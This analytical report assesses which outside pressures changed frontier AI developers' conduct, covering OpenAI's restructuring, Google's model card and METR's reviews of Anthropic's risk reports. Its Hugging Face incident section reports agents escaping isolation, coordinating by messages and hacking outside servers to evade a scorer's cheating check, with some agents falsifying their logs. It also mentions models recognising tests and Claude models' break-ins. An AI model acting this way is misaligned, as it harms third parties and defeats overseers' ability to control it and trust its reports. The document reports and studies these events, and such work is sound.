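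The evidence that outsiders influenced OpenAI is strong. OpenAI may already have been preparing new paperwork for future leavers, but that doesn't explain why it suddenly released people from agreements they had signed years earlier. The evidence is weakest on whether outsiders demanded the change, because the demand was mostly implicit in Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and Piper's questions. The change appears to have lasted, although former staff must still keep the company's secrets.

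### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. Encode and a group of former employees filed briefs supporting parts of Musk's lawsuit against the plan. Dozens of California nonprofits petitioned the state's attorney general. In April 2025 former staff, legal scholars and AI researchers published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in charge.

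On 5 May OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Altman told staff that the company had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. In October the attorneys general accepted a revised plan, with safety conditions attached.

OpenAI credited its critics, which companies rarely do, so the evidence linking their demands to the change is good. It is harder to tell whether the attorneys general would have acted without the campaign. Delaware's attorney general had begun her review in 2024, before most of the letters, and overseeing charities was already part of both officials' job. The officials also had unusual leverage, because SoftBank could cut a large investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. The evidence is therefore strong that the officials and campaigners together changed the plan, and moderate that the campaigners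 made a difference of their own.

The campaigners did not get everything they wanted. Many had also asked OpenAI to keep its cap on investors' profits, which the new structure removed, and to give the nonprofit a more independent board.

### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The year before, at a summit in Seoul, it had promised to be open about how it tested its most capable models. On 3 April a Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the card would follow once the model was generally available.

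Google published the card on 16 April. Critics called it thin, and Google released a fuller version later that month. Google had said it would publish the card at general availability, which came only in June, so the card appeared about two months early. Press criticism may well have hurried the company, but it had also begun offering the model more widely in early April, which would have been a reason to publish anyway. The evidence that criticism changed Google's conduct is therefore moderate at best.

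In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. The letter can't have prompted the safety report, which was already four months old. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name the outside bodies that had tested each model.

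Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and it does not appear to have adopted any of the three requests as a general rule. It did publish safety documents at about the same time as its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November. But by then California had passed SB 53, which would soon make such reports compulsory, and the law explains the timing better than the letter does.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

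METR's reviews leave a much clearer trail, because METR published what it had objected to before and after Anthropic's revisions.

#### The March review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the work people gave it. Anthropic shared a draft of the report with METR on 11 February, received METR's criticisms on 25 February, and produced a new version on 3 March. METR then dropped two objections it had classed as significant and six it had classed as minor.

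One of the two significant objections was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, although a model might also acquire them earlier in training. The other was that Anthropic should say more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in claims that tests could disprove.

The evidence of influence is strong, since Anthropic revised the text within a week of receiving the criticisms and METR attributes the revisions to its review and correspondence. But Anthropic changed an argument about a model that customers were already using, and METR's two main objections still stood after the revisions. METR thought Opus 4.6 might behave better in Anthropic's tests because it could tell it was being tested, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own. METR also advised Anthropic to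 monitor close to 100% of its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10%. There is no public information on whether Anthropic did so because of this advice.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It acknowledged in its summary that it was partly reassured by weeks of public use of the model without a major incident (METR, 2026).

#### The May review

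METR's next review covered the risk that AI might automate research, including AI research. Anthropic had based its case mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this was weak evidence:

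- The most sceptical answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
- The survey's title and wording told staff that Anthropic hoped to use it to rule a danger in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five people at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them, but not the others, to clarify what they meant.
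- AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers completely, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. On the original evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed only because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research in the months since its release.

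After this serious criticism, METR expected Anthropic to make only two corrections: to describe the missing answer accurately, and to add the word "modest" to its account of the improvements the survey had asked about. METR's objections to the survey itself remained. This is good evidence that an evaluator can get a company to correct a factual error, but also that the company can do so without changing its argument.

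#### Later changes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is weak evidence that METR influenced the company. The report has a new threshold for automated AI research and lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR's reviews discussed both matters, but other researchers had long worried about models recognising tests, and older versions of Anthropic's policy had already treated a sharp acceleration of research as a danger.

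There is a better case that METR changed the terms of its own access. Anthropic could veto publication of the March and May reviews, and METR wrote in both that it wanted to limit the company to redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was still subject to a veto, which Anthropic did not use. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic had a redaction right and no veto. The evidence that METR caused this change is moderate. METR had asked for exactly this, but the change came after Amodei's public pledge on embedded evaluators, and that pledge had several possible causes.

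### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Agents stuck on impossible tasks left one another messages on a shared internal server, reached the internet, and used credentials exposed there to break into Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An OpenAI security alert flagged the activity on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant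 the exchanges were.

#### What METR could establish

On 28 July METR proposed that developers keep records of such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI agreed to an investigation the next day, and six of the investigation's seven questions closely resembled ones in METR's proposal. METR's ideas clearly shaped the investigation, but the published proposal probably did not prompt it, since the two organisations must have been negotiating already.

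*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that one or two agents had earlier been thought responsible.

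They also clarified why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but their recorded reasoning showed that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to evade. About 7% of the agents in the records falsified parts of their own logs, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot.

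One small episode meets all four tests. At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the set now covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

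The investigation had important limits:

- **Scope:** OpenAI excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training, the later break-in to its own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. The investigators could describe what the agents did, but not assess why OpenAI took so long to notice.
- **Access to the model:** They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down.
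- **Analysis:** There was far too much text for people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.
- **Publication:** OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It let them quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, while their private report had more than 100.

To their credit, the investigators also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but the admission shows how dependence on an invitation can influence even a critical report.

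OpenAI and the investigators published their findings on the same day (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's account mostly confirmed what people knew, while the outside report shocked him (*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, 2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside work informed the company's analysis. But OpenAI attributed its new safeguards, such as better-isolated test environments and much more monitoring, to the incident and to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It would probably have adopted most of them without METR.

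#### Where the September pledges came from

Within about three weeks of METR's report, Amodei and Altman promised to embed outside evaluators. The report probably helped prompt the promises, because it showed that outsiders could work inside a company during a crisis and find useful information. But it may not fully explain them, since a permanent presence goes well beyond the investigations after serious incidents that METR had proposed in July.

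There are several other explanations. In the passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei says that embedded evaluators would make it possible to verify promises to slow down AI development. He was responding to a wider argument about the speed of AI progress, in which Coxon and other insiders issued warnings the same month. METR had also been gaining access for some time, and had spent three weeks inside Anthropic before the incident. Altman may have wanted to match a competitor. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter can't have caused either pledge, because it appeared on 18 September, after both.

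Anthropic also had to account for four break-ins by its Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, and it contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is not influence as defined above, because nobody knew of the fourth case and METR had not asked about it, but preparing evidence for an outsider did lead the company to find the error in its search.

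There is weak evidence that METR's investigation alone led to the pledges, and moderate evidence that the incidents and the insiders' warnings together led to them.

### Objections that changed nothing

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training. No leading developer announced one, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI that July. The demand was clear and widely publicized, but the signatories had no way to penalize a company that ignored it. A company that paused alone would also have lost ground to its competitors.

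Customers have had mixed results. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. In January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Thousands of people signed petitions against the removal, but OpenAI carried it out in February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Customers have power when there are enough of them, but they may not use it to promote safety. Many of these users were attached to a model that critics had faulted for flattering people too much.

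### Which levers worked

| Who acted | Lever | What changed | Did it last? | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Vox, 2024 | Employees, publicity | OpenAI freed former staff to criticise it | Apparently | Strong |
| Campaigners and two attorneys general, 2025 | Law, publicity, former employees | OpenAI's nonprofit kept control | So far | Strong together, moderate for campaigners alone |
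| Journalists, April 2025 | Publicity | Google published a model card sooner than planned | No general promise followed | Moderate at best |
| British parliamentarians, August 2025 | Publicity | Nothing clearly due to the letter | – | Weak |
| METR, March 2026 | Access | Anthropic revised parts of its argument | Main objections remained | Strong |
| METR, May 2026 | Access | Anthropic agreed to two corrections | Survey remained the main evidence | Strong, for a small change |
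| METR, by November 2026 | Access, publicity | Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's work | Too early to tell | Moderate |
| METR and Redwood Research, August 2026 | Access | OpenAI supplied fuller records | For one investigation | Strong |
| METR, insiders and others, September 2026 | Access, employees, publicity | Two developers pledged to embed evaluators | Partly kept | Moderate together, weak for METR's report alone |
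| Signatories of the pause letter, 2023 | Publicity | Nothing | – | None |
| ChatGPT users, 2025–26 | Customers | OpenAI restored GPT-4o | About six months | Strong |

Publicity was the most common form of pressure in these cases, but it worked best when someone could also penalize the developer or produce documents. Piper had the exit agreements, and the campaigners could appeal to two officials who could go to court. The parliamentarians and the pause letter's signatories had neither advantage. Former employees helped in both of the OpenAI cases from 2024 and 2025, as sources or as credible critics.

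The clearest evidence of influence comes from cases in which outsiders had access, but most of the resulting changes were small, usually to a document or to the evaluator's own working conditions. The evidence is clear partly because METR tends to publish its objections alongside the company's response. The largest change, to OpenAI's restructuring, required legal authority. Outsiders did not stop a developer from releasing a model in any of these cases.

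Any list of these cases exaggerates how often outsiders succeed, because people remember successful campaigns better than failed ones. Suppose outsiders make 100 demands and developers accept 10. If journalists report all 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 failures, half of the recorded cases will be successes, although the true rate is one in ten. Campaigners who need to impress donors add to the distortion, as do companies that want to look responsive.

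The record also omits some influence. For example, a contract may bar an evaluator from disclosing that it persuaded a company to delay a model. For a fairer count, researchers could list every public request made to frontier developers in a given year, check 12 months later whether each was met, and ask evaluators how many private requests they had made and how many the companies had accepted.
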